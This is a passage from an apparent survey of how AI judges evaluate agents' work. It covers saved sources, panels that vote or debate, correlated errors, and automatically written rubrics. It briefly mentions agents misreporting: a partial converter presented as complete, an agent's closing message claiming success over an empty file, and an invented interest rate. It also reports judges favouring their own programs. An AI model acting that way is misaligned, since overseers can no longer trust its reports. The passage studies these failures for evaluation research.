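
If a shop raises a price after an agent reports it, a judge that opens the page later will wrongly mark the answer as incorrect. *Mind2Web 2* reduces this risk by saving the text and a screenshot of every cited page before judging begins. When a website blocks the program that saves pages, a person saves the page manually.

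A page may also disappear. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a citation to an official science website whose domain no longer existed at the time of the check, so nobody could assess the claim. An invented address can produce the same error message. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) warns that methods for comparing a claim with its source's content fail silently when the address is fabricated. An archived copy can show that a dead page once existed and what it contained.

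Judges have more difficulty when sources disagree. In the *Mind2Web 2* case with conflicting years, one cited page gave 2016 and the other 2017. The judge accepted 2016 because its rule requires only one supporting source, while the human evaluator relied on the other page and rejected 2016. Conflicting evidence also caused 7% of the disagreements that Badshah and colleagues examined. Their judge sometimes relied too much on the sources it found first, and it cannot give more reliable sources more weight.

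A judge can also miss the decisive line in a source if the source is summarized or cut short first. In *SAGE*, the final judge sees summaries of the search excerpts, not the excerpts themselves. If a summary of `tablekit`'s release notes mentioned "changes to loading options" but left out the removal of `skip_errors`, the judge would have to search again to find it. Onweller and colleagues' relevance check reads only the first 5,000 characters of a source, so it misses anything that appears later. Keeping the original passage alongside the summary lets the judge, or a person, go back to it.

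### "A source says so" and "it is true"

*CompareDR* requires two verdicts on each claim. The citation verdict may use only the sources that the report cited for the claim, while the factual verdict may use all the evidence collected. If the cited page doesn't support a claim but another page does, the claim passes the factual check but fails the citation check.

*Mind2Web 2* mostly checks whether the cited pages support an answer's claims. It assumes that those pages are truthful and treats source credibility as outside its scope, so an agent can pass by accurately repeating an error from a website. *SAGE* checks whether the claim is true and ignores the answer's citations, but it still depends on what its searches return. If several websites repeat the same outdated claim, the judge has no basis for rejecting it.

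Even a reliable source may be out of date. OpenReward's Wikipedia search uses a 2018 copy of the encyclopedia, made five years before Germán's perfect game. A judge that looked up the baseball question there would find good support for the outdated answer that Hernández pitched the most recent perfect game.

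## Panels of judges: dividing the work, voting and debate

Most of the judges described so far reach their verdicts alone, although CodeVisionary ends with three scorers that negotiate. A panel can correct one judge's mistakes, but it can also repeat them and make them seem more credible. The outcome depends on what each judge checks, what information it gets from the others, and how the panel combines their opinions into one verdict.

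### Three ways to organize a panel

Suppose three judges grade `sales.xlsx`, the spreadsheet from the earlier example, against the original data. They could divide the work, vote or debate.

| | Dividing the work | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each judge does | One counts the rows, one compares the totals, one checks the dates | Each grades the whole file alone | Each grades the whole file, then reads the others' reasons and may revise |
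| What passes between judges | Nothing, or a finding that a later judge needs | Nothing | Verdicts and reasons |
| What closes the case | A rule for combining the parts, or a final judge | A count of the votes | A vote after the last round, or a final judge |

In Multi-Agent Verification, one of the systems that You and colleagues survey, each judge verifies a different aspect of an answer and approves or rejects it. The judges don't confer, and the system adds up their approvals.

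Adding up approvals works well for ranking several answers, but it is risky for a single pass-or-fail verdict. A spreadsheet with correct dates and totals but hundreds of duplicate rows that cancel out would still get two approvals out of three. Requiring every judge's approval avoids this, but it also rejects more good work. If four judges each recognize good work 95% of the time and err independently, work that is good in all four respects passes only $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of the time.

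Judges can also divide the work by forming a chain. For example, one judge extracts the medical findings from a report and the next scores them. You et al. point out that people can trace the verdict back through the intermediate results, but that an early mistake constrains every later step.

Debates differ mainly in who makes the final decision. In CourtEval, which *When AIs Judge AIs* describes, a grader proposes a score, a critic challenges it, a defender responds, and the grader revises the score. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) uses a simpler setup with one judge and a critic that is encouraged to disagree, and the judge's last opinion is final. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024), a separate jury reads the debate transcript and votes, and the scores a judge gave during the debate break any tie.

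Some systems combine these arrangements. *M-MAD*, by Feng, Su and colleagues, splits the criteria for machine translation quality into separate dimensions and also uses debate.

### The arithmetic of voting

Let each of three judges be right with probability $p$, and let their errors be independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$P_{\text{majority}} = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

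For $p = 0.85$ this gives $0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939$, so the panel is right 93.9% of the time. Five such judges would reach 97.3%. But if the judges always make the same errors, the panel stays at 85%.

Voting also increases the error rate when judges are wrong more often than right. If three independent judges are each correct with probability $p = 0.45$, their majority is correct 42.5% of the time.

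Copies of one model can share errors even when each gives its verdict separately. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the requirements and 45% of the time on the rest, perhaps because it misunderstands a certain kind of database. Its average accuracy is 85%. A majority vote among three copies raises accuracy on the easier requirements to 99.3% but lowers it to 42.5% on the harder ones. Overall, the panel is right 87.9% of the time, which is closer to the single model's 85% than to the 93.9% expected if the judges' errors were independent.

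Repeated sampling therefore removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not those that come from the model's training or from a misleading prompt. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a majority vote over repeated judgments by GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy by 4 percentage points and removed 19% of the errors, which implies that the error rate fell from about 21% to 17%. If the errors had been independent, three votes would have been enough to raise accuracy by nearly 10 points.

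Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agreement between models may reflect shared training data or style preferences. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) found that the binomial distribution, which treats votes as independent, describes panels of models poorly, and that a distribution that allows accuracy to differ between groups of cases fits much better.

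Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, use a formula that shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra judges. For $K$ judges with error rate $\epsilon$ and average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,\bigl[1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With $\rho = 0$, the variance shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. With $\rho = 0.5$, three judges reduce it only as much as 1.5 independent ones would, and even a very large panel does no better than two independent judges.

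The team tested this on small models with up to 14 billion parameters, which were given the reference answer and had to decide whether a solution to a problem was correct. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Laddha and colleagues then tried all ten possible three-member panels from the five best judges. The best panel reached 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 percentage points for three times as many model calls, and some of the other panels did worse than Phi-4 alone.

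### ChatEval and the value of different roles

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early debate system for judging. It gives several copies of one model different roles, such as a critic or a member of the general public, and has them discuss which of two chatbot answers is better. In the default setup, two judges speak in turn for two rounds, each seeing what the other has written. They don't have to agree. The system takes a majority vote when the judges compare answers and an average when they give scores.

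In one example, three judges compare two similar lists of tips for dealing with stress. The first prefers the more detailed list. Another points out that the shorter one may suit someone who is overwhelmed and needs quick advice. The panel ends with a tie, which was also the human verdict.

The main test had 80 questions, with a majority vote of three people as the reference label.

| | Agreement rate |
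|---|---|
| ChatGPT, one judge | 53.8% |
| ChatGPT, two judges with identical roles | 53.8% |
| ChatGPT, two judges with different roles | 60.0% |
| GPT-4, one judge | 61.3% |
| GPT-4, two judges with different roles | 63.8% |
| Individual human annotators, average | 71.7% |

The judges with identical roles did no better than one judge. The team set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so two copies with the same instructions probably had little to disagree about. Giving the judges different roles helped, but on 80 questions it produced only five more correct verdicts for ChatGPT and two more for GPT-4.

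Accuracy was 60% when three judges wrote in turn and 55% when they wrote simultaneously. Accuracy was highest with three or four roles, at 62.5%, and fell with five. Longer discussions brought no clear improvement, which the authors suspect is because the growing transcript makes the prompt harder to use.

A second test compared ChatEval's ratings of chatbot dialogue with human ratings. *When AIs Judge AIs* reports that ChatEval's correlations with the human ratings were 10% to 16% higher than those of single-agent prompting, but these figures come from a comparison with G-Eval, a different single-model method. The debate raised the average correlation by only 3% to 4% over GPT-4 judging alone with Chan and colleagues' own prompt, and it lowered the correlation for groundedness, one of the four qualities rated.

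ChatEval's results therefore don't show how much the judges gain from reading one another's reasons. A vote among judges with different roles, without discussion, would have been a useful comparison.

### MAJ-Eval and CollabEval

People wrote ChatEval's roles by hand. MAJ-Eval, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, derives them from documents such as research papers. For summaries of medical texts, the documents might show that doctors care about clinical accuracy while patients care about readability. MAJ-Eval then creates judges for each group, has the judges within each group debate, and uses another model to combine the results into scores for several qualities.

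The team reports that in education and medicine, these scores matched experts' ratings better than conventional metrics and existing text-only judges did. This supports the design as a whole, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the debate from that of better criteria. A single judge with the same criteria might get much of the improvement.

CollabEval uses different models instead of different roles. In *CollabEval* (2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon describe a panel made up of Mistral Large, Llama 3 70B and two Claude 3 models. It works in three phases:

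1. Each judge gives a verdict, a confidence score and a justification without seeing the others. If all agree, the process ends.
2. Otherwise, the judges read one another's assessments, state where they agree and disagree, and update their own. They speak in random order, for up to three rounds.
3. If they still disagree, or if a round leaves their verdicts unchanged, a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the whole history and decides.

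The team tested the panel on 1,600 summaries of news articles. People had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Accuracy here is the share of scores that match the human score.

| | CollabEval | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49.5% | 47.7% |
| Coherence | 40.4% | 38.9% |
| Fluency | 46.9% | 46.8% |
| Consistency | 48.2% | 55.9% |

The panel was slightly ahead on three qualities, but Mistral Large alone was much better on consistency. We would expect this if three weaker judges can outvote or persuade a strong one. Still, an evaluator might not know in advance which model judges each quality best, and the panel avoided the worst results, such as Claude 3 Haiku's 12.6% on consistency. The panel's small gains could also come partly from the final judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the panel's members. The table doesn't include its accuracy on its own.

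### When to stop talking

CollabEval ends a discussion when all the judges agree or when none has changed its verdict since the last round. These rules are easy to apply because they require only the verdicts. More discussion is unlikely to change a unanimous result, and if no verdict has changed, another round will probably repeat the same arguments.

Other systems measure agreement more finely. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a model rates how closely the debaters' positions align after each round, on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistical test then determines whether the ratings so far are enough to stop the debate, given the error rates the user will accept. According to the paper, this saves computation but doesn't improve the answers.

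In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) end the debate when the panel's accuracy settles. After each round, they count how many of seven judges are right on each question in a batch and fit a distribution to the counts. They stop once the largest gap between the cumulative curves of successive rounds has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. This usually took four to seven rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point compared with the full ten rounds.

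However, counting correct verdicts requires reference labels. Evaluators could use the method on labeled examples to choose the number of rounds, but they couldn't use it in this form to decide when to end a debate if they don't know the correct verdict.

None of these rules can distinguish a correct consensus from a shared mistake. In the experiments by Hu, Tan and colleagues, the number of correct judges varied widely at first, but within two rounds most panels had either all seven right or all seven wrong. An initial four-to-three split would have shown an evaluator that the case was difficult, but the split disappeared during the debate.

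*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) tries to estimate correctness directly. It compares the current state of a debate with similar states in past debates whose outcomes are known, and calculates a lower bound on the chance that the answer is right. The user sets a limit on the risk of acting on a wrong answer. Some of that limit is reserved for statistical error and imperfect matching between debates, and the rest determines the threshold for stopping. For example, a user who accepts a 10% risk might reserve 2 points for statistical error and 3 for imperfect matching. The panel would then act only if the lower bound reached 95%, and otherwise defer. The guarantee depends on past debates being good guides to the current one, and they may not be for a new type of task.

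A debating panel also needs a good way to choose its final answer, as well as a good time to stop. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to do both jobs, then tested each job separately on five sets of questions. Averaging its published results gives 57.3% accuracy when the model did both, 51.9% when it only chose the answer after a fixed three rounds, and 52.3% when it only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer.

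### Does debate beat a vote?

A debate usually starts with several independent answers and ends with a vote, so its results include any gain from voting alone. To separate the two effects, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a model answer questions on seven benchmarks. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. The debates differed in whether each copy saw all the others' answers, only some of them, or a version put together by a central agent.

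| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst form of debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |

The vote beat the best debates with a third as many answers, five per question instead of 15. Most of these tasks involve answering questions rather than judging someone else's work. The closest to judging is HH-RLHF, which tests whether a model's preferences between responses match people's. Debate did slightly better there, but no method exceeded 54%.

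Hu, Tan and colleagues tested debate on judging tasks and reached a more favorable conclusion. They compared voting and debate among seven copies of the same model, repeating the test with several models and six datasets. Debate was more accurate than voting in 15 of 22 comparisons and less accurate in 6, with one tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, gained from debate on all six datasets. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can identify the answer that follows the instructions, debate raised its accuracy from 77.8% to 81.8%.

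But debate sometimes lost by a wide margin. On BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% with a vote to 74.0% with debate, below the 78.7% of a single judge. Averaged over all 22 comparisons, debate's advantage was only about 0.3 percentage points, and many of the differences were smaller than the reported standard errors. Debate also used up to ten rounds of seven model calls each, while the vote used seven calls in total. With as many calls as the longest debates, the vote could have included about 70 judgments.

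Neither experiment held the number of calls equal across the methods it compared. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites a comparison at equal budgets by Wunderlich and colleagues. Debate or other ways of combining answers did better at some budgets, and voting over repeated samples did better at others. Debate therefore has no general advantage, and an evaluator with a fixed budget should test voting with more samples before trying debate.

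Laddha and colleagues found no benefit from debate in their judging task. Three judges critiqued one another for up to five rounds, and every debate was less accurate than its strongest member alone, by at least 0.69 points. The best debate between different models fell 3.29 points short of its strongest member. The judges already had the reference answer and only had to say "correct" or "incorrect", which left little to discuss.

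### When discussion corrects errors and when it spreads them

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a simple model of how debaters change their minds. Think of a debater's confidence as a tally, with $\alpha$ points for the correct answer out of $A$ points in total, so its confidence in that answer is $p = \alpha / A$. It reads $n$ answers from its peers and adds a point for each one. If the peers are on average as likely to be right as the debater itself, about $np$ of those points go to the correct answer, and the debater's expected confidence becomes

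$$\frac{\alpha + np}{A + n} = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p$$

Some debates move toward the truth and others away from it, but the average doesn't change, a pattern called a martingale. Choi and colleagues found that the debaters' average accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round.

This may also explain why a vote after a debate can be worse than a vote before it. Even if individual judges are right as often as before, their errors are no longer independent once they have read one another's answers, and if they all agree, a final vote adds nothing.

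Hu, Tan and colleagues prove the opposite, that debate improves on an initial majority vote. They assume that at least one judge starts with the right understanding of the task, and that this understanding makes the evidence more plausible than any wrong one does. Correct reasons then have more influence than incorrect ones. In Choi and colleagues' model, a debater only counts answers, so a good argument has no more weight than a bad one. The dispute is therefore largely about whether language models can recognize the better argument, which probably varies with the model and the task.

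Debate corrected some errors when the debaters had different roles that were relevant to the questions. When Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist for medical questions, the best debate reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a vote. But roles such as mathematician and economist didn't help on school mathematics, where the best debate reached 89.0%, compared with 93.7% for the vote.

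On simple arithmetic, where the copies had no special roles, discussion did much more damage. A vote of five Qwen models was right 99% of the time, but after three rounds in which every copy saw all the others' answers, the panel was right only 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a single model. Laddha and colleagues suggest that this can happen in judging when a confident wrong verdict persuades a judge that was originally right. A judge that sees only another judge's verdict has little to check.

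To see how much debates lose in this way, Choi and colleagues tried an artificial version in which any copy that found the correct answer kept it. With Qwen and five rounds, average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. This version can't be used in practice because it needs the correct answer in advance, and it also inflates accuracy because each copy gets several attempts and keeps its first success. A practical version, in which a copy keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority, reached 75%, which was better than an ordinary debate but below the 77% from a vote with no debate.

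Judges can also argue without changing their minds. Qian had panels of two or three models, including recent ones from the GPT-5.6 family, discuss 50 questions about political and social opinions. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. Yet the models ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of cases. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so these results don't measure accuracy, but they suggest that telling a critic to disagree can produce more disagreement without making any judge more likely to change a wrong verdict.

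### Debate without new evidence

When no judge gathers new evidence, a debate can help only by making better use of what is already in the prompt. One judge may notice an error message that the others missed, or see that two parts of a report contradict each other. It can then show the others where to look, which it couldn't do by voting. Debate is most likely to help with long or complicated material, and least likely when all the judges misunderstand the same short text in the same way.

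If three text-only judges all accepted the agent's closing message in the empty spreadsheet example, their agreement would only make the false pass look more reliable than one from a single judge.

Debate can help more when the participants have different evidence. Qian describes an experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2024) in which debaters argued in front of a weaker judge. Debate clearly beat direct questioning when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Those debates gave the judge information from the article, not just arguments about shared text. Results on other tasks were mixed.

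A panel of agent judges can use discussion in the same way. Suppose two judges read only the closing message and pass the spreadsheet, while a third lists the folder and sees that the file is zero bytes. If the panel votes, it accepts the empty file two to one. If the third judge instead shares the folder listing, the others have a reason to change their verdicts, and any judge that doubts the listing can list the folder again.

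## Who writes the requirements

Because the user asked for 12,000 records, a judge can conclude that the agent failed from a folder listing that shows `sales.xlsx` at zero bytes. If the request had been "tidy up the sales data", the judge could open every file and still not know whether the agent had succeeded. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* that judging requires criteria, and they consider writing the criteria the harder problem.

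People still write most requirements, and it takes a long time. The judges in *Mind2Web 2* took at least 1,000 hours to build. ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of 101 research questions, took more than 2,800 hours of expert work, according to Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) in *DREAM*. That is about 28 hours per question. The first agent judge cost $30.58 to run, but that doesn't include the work of writing DevAI's 365 requirements. In *Auto-Eval Judge*, Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues (2025) criticize that judge because nobody can use it on a new set of tasks until someone has written requirements for them.

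### How people wrote DevAI's requirements

Zhuge and colleagues first drafted the requests, choosing small AI projects to keep costs down. Each request also included standard instructions for the agent to save and run its code.

They then split each request into requirements that were "explicit, binary, and straightforward to evaluate". The speech task, for example, calls for "robust" audio preprocessing and the extraction of MFCCs, a standard numerical description of sound. The team made the preprocessing one requirement and the MFCCs another. Whether preprocessing is "robust" has no clear yes-or-no answer, so that became one of the unscored preferences. The team chose requirements that are necessary for a project to succeed but not sufficient.

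The team then linked the requirements using a seven-step process based on established methods for data projects. These links can make one mistake count several times. In the hidden-text task, when the score takes prerequisites into account, an agent that hides the word "FUTURE" perfectly in an image smaller than 1080p fails both the size and text requirements. In the Mona Lisa task, the requirement to record the processing time depends on the requirement to make the style adjustable, although an agent could easily do one without the other.

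Finally, two people reviewed and edited the whole dataset, one after the other. They looked for contradictions, unclear language and content that didn't suit the field, and found "a moderate number of errors", which the paper doesn't describe further. They missed that the hidden-text request also asks the agent to verify manually that the text is in the images, which none of the three requirements covers. They also left in the word "tuned", which the judge and the human evaluators later interpreted differently.

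### Making a vague request checkable

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the duplicates in our customer list", which is a file named `customers.csv`.

A requirement such as "the agent has handled duplicates properly" is weak because it doesn't define a duplicate, so two judges could inspect the same file and disagree.

Requiring the script to call `drop_duplicates`, a Python library function, would be easy to check but no better. An agent that removed the duplicates another way would fail this requirement, while one that called the function on the wrong columns would pass. The instructions in *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, rule out criteria like this. A criterion should reward a correct result, whichever valid method produced it.

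A strong requirement would be "each email address in `customers.csv` appears exactly once in the cleaned list, ignoring capitalization". A short script can check this, and the agent can use any method to meet it.

However, the strong requirement contains a decision that the user never made. Two members of a family may share an email address, and the agent would have to delete one of their records to pass. The requirement also doesn't specify which phone number to keep if two records list different ones. An agent judge could show that the decision matters by opening the file and finding 40 addresses that are each shared by people with different first names, but only the user can make the decision.

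### Agentic Rubrics: a checklist from the repository

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of requirements for software repairs. Their rubric agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, gets a description of the problem and a copy of the project from before the repair. It has 30 turns to search the project, read files and run commands. It can't see the benchmark's hidden tests, the developers' own fix or the project's version history.

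The agent then writes a checklist, usually with about 20 items, in four groups:

- **File change:** the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
- **Spec alignment:** the patch does what the problem description asks.
- **Integrity:** the patch doesn't weaken tests or make unrelated changes.
- **Runtime:** the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each item has a weight $w_i$ of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). GPT-5 reads the problem description, the checklist and a patch, and gives each item a score $s_i$ of 1 or 0. The patch's total score is

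$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

GPT-5 never runs the patch, so it grades even the runtime items by reading. The system does all its exploration before it receives any patch, and it uses the same checklist for every patch for a given problem. Writing a checklist cost about $0.25 and grading a patch $0.003.

To test the method, the team had two Qwen models each write 16 patches for every one of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The system submitted the highest-scoring patch, and the benchmark's hidden tests checked whether it solved the problem.

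| How the system chose among 16 patches | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| A model's estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

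Agentic Rubrics beat the best alternative by 3.5 points on one model's patches and 4.0 on the other's. The method achieved around 60% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random selection. Its lead is fairly small given the ±2.2-point uncertainty the paper reports for the 54.2% result, though comparing the methods on the same patches removes some of the noise.

Exploring the repository made the checklist items more specific. The model searched the code and named the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`, whereas without access to the repository the same model wrote that a patch should change the file "that contains HTML generation logic". Removing access lowered the results by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. With Qwen3-32B, the checklists went from ahead of a model's direct estimate to slightly behind it.

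Which model wrote the checklist also mattered. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, checklists from the strongest models gave results of about 54%, but those from Qwen3-32B gave only about 43%, worse than choosing the patch most similar to the others. Changing the grader had less effect, and results ranged from 52.6% with GPT-5 mini to 55.0% with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

### Useful and poor criteria in one checklist

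In one problem, Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, crashed when a user saved a figure with a smaller chart set inside it. A Qwen3-32B patch avoided the crash by treating the inset chart as having no size. The patch passed the hidden tests, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when laying out the saved figure. The checklist required insets to keep their correct size and position, so it covered a fault the tests missed.

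The same checklist required the patch to set the variable `self.figure` in a particular function before calling another function. A correct repair that worked differently would lose points.

This kind of overspecification seems common. The developers' own fixes all pass the tests, but they averaged only 0.82 out of 1 on Sonnet 4.5's checklists. They tended to lose points on the file-change items, which could be too strict about where the edit should go.

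Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-5 assess the checklists' judgments on 100 problems, using the developers' fixes and the tests as a guide. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 rated 54% of the failed items useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It rated the other 46% poor because they demanded one particular solution, repeated other items, or contradicted the problem description or the tests. Even when the checklist and the tests agreed, it rated 22% of the judgments poor. These percentages are rough, since GPT-5 was also the grader.

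### Auto-Eval Judge: a checklist from the task description

Bhonsle and colleagues designed Auto-Eval Judge to work in any field without supplied requirements. It turns the task description into yes-or-no questions about what the task explicitly requires, then filters out those that are redundant or only loosely relevant. Next, it looks for evidence in the agent's log. It sends questions about facts or code to a team of agents that can browse the web and run programs, and answers the rest by reasoning.

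In one task, the agent had to name the city where certain insect specimens ended up, "without abbreviations". It answered "St. Petersburg". One question on the checklist was whether the name contained an abbreviation, and the judge rejected the answer because "St." is short for "Saint", which is strict but follows the instructions. Another question was only whether the agent had named a city, so any city would pass.

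The judge agreed with human evaluation on 26 of 42 general reasoning and web tasks, compared with 24 for a text-only judge that saw only the final output. It agreed on 28 of 38 programming tasks, and the text-only judge agreed on 24. But the agent had completed 28 of those 38 tasks, so a judge that passed everything would have done just as well. The tests also measured the whole system, so they don't show how good the checklists were.

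Some of the checklists were plainly wrong. One task asked the agent to play the vampire hunter Van Helsing, and its checklist included "Did the AI agent travel to the village of Sirnea as instructed?" The journey took place only in the story, so the judge could not find evidence of it.

### DREAM: checks for research reports

A task description helps even less with a research report, because the question doesn't contain the facts the report should include. Ben Avraham and colleagues therefore have an agent research the question before writing the checks. The agent turns the key facts into yes-or-no questions. It also writes questions about the report's reasoning, each with a plan for comparing the report with independent sources.

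For a question about TikTok's legal status in the United States, an existing benchmark only required the report to give a deadline for selling the company's American operations, so a report with an old deadline could pass. DREAM's agent looked up the deadline and required the report to give it as January 23, 2026.

The team tested this on 20 topics where the facts change quickly. Reports based on current information scored 79 on DREAM's coverage questions, those limited to what was known in January 2025 scored 45, and those limited to January 2024 scored 22. The existing benchmark's comprehensiveness score was no lower for the January 2025 reports than for the current ones. The team also inserted faulty reasoning into reports on 10 topics, which lowered DREAM's reasoning score by about 40% on average and the existing benchmark's score by about 9%.

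People also rated the checks for relevance, clarity and whether a judge could verify them, on a scale converted to 0–1. For the reasoning checks, they rated the plans as well.

| Who wrote the checks | Coverage questions | Reasoning checks |
|---|---|---|
| A model alone | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| An agent without search | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| An agent with search | 0.92 | 0.93 |

These ratings cover only the checks the agent wrote, so a set of checks could score highly and still omit the most important fact. If the agent relied on a bad source, its checks would penalize accurate reports. A question with a specific date is useful only until the date changes.

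### Missing and invented requirements

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse judges do when a model, rather than a person, writes the rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, favoring hard cases in which the worse answer might be longer or better formatted. People wrote a rubric for each pair from the instruction alone. Text-only judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written rubric.

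| Accuracy | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Giving the judges more computing power did not close the gap. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. Part of the gap may exist because people also decided which answers were better, so the human rubrics and the reference labels reflect similar standards. The judges also had no tools, and Agentic Rubrics and DREAM both suggest that exploring or searching before writing criteria leads to better ones.

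Rubrics generated by five methods contained only 26% to 54% of the requirements that people had written. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Some of these may have been good ideas that people overlooked, but others were clearly wrong. One user asked for Java code to convert every SQL query into a query for MongoDB, which works very differently. The human rubric required the answer to say that this was unrealistic and to define which queries it covered. The generated rubric left that out and required a particular software library the user had never mentioned. With this rubric, the judge accepted a partial converter presented as complete and rejected the answer that acknowledged its limits.

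A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which simple generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

Models also have trouble turning good criteria into working checks. Zhou and colleagues found that coding assistants made sensible plans to assess meaning but wrote code that counted keywords. The assistants also produced more than 12 measures per agent, often for things like speed rather than success. Only 17.5% of a baseline assistant's evaluations ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt. Detailed instructions and templates for writing evaluations raised this to 65%.

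### Criteria fitted to one solution

Making criteria more precise can also make them too narrow. In *C2* (2026), researchers trained a model to write more useful rubrics, then examined 80 from before training and 80 from after, without knowing which were which. The share of ambiguous rubrics fell from 33.8% to 5.0%, and the share missing a key condition fell from 21.3% to 10.0%. But the share that demanded more than the task required rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. That is an increase of only five rubrics, but the checklists in Agentic Rubrics had the same weakness.

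A rubric can also fit the work being graded too closely. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model wrote and scored a rubric in one step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. The paper's system now generates the rubric from the task alone, before the judge sees the agent's work.

An agent judge can still adapt to an unexpected solution if it decides what counts as success beforehand and how to check it afterward. For the customer list, the rule about email addresses would stay the same, but the judge would look for the cleaned list wherever the agent had saved it.

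Some requirements depend on what the agent finds. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when organic are unavailable, Rosset and colleagues write a criterion for each case in advance. The judge then drops the criterion that doesn't apply, based on what the shop had in stock.

### When one model writes everything

Suppose a model writes a practice task about savings but leaves out the interest rate. An agent built on the same model assumes 3% and calculates a total. The same model then writes a rubric that checks the arithmetic, and passes the answer. The task, rubric and verdict are consistent with each other, but the answer depends on an interest rate that the agent made up.

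In a similar case from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". With a generated rubric, the judge accepted an answer that assumed a 3% rate and rejected one that asked for the rate. The human rubric led to the opposite verdicts.

Generating rubrics again with the same model may not reveal the problem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites research which found that rubrics from one model are consistent with one another but differ considerably from those of other models.

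A model may also be biased toward its own work when it applies a rubric. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had text-only judges predict whether programs would pass given tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing test when it had written the program as when an unrelated model had. It was right 97% of the time overall, so the ratio compares small error rates. Most other judges showed a much weaker bias on this task, and some showed none. In a separate experiment on following instructions, a majority vote of five models from different companies reduced the bias but did not remove it.

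Running the tests would avoid this bias, but wouldn't help if they checked for the wrong thing. Using different models for different jobs offers some protection. In Agentic Rubrics, Qwen models wrote the patches, Claude wrote the checklists and GPT-5 assigned the grades. Still, the strongest safeguard was that the final results came from tests that people wrote.

### What people still have to check

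Human reviewers first need to settle questions that only the user or an expert can answer, such as whether two customers may share an email address. They also need to notice when a task is impossible or lacks essential information. For PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, the papers' own authors helped check the rubrics.

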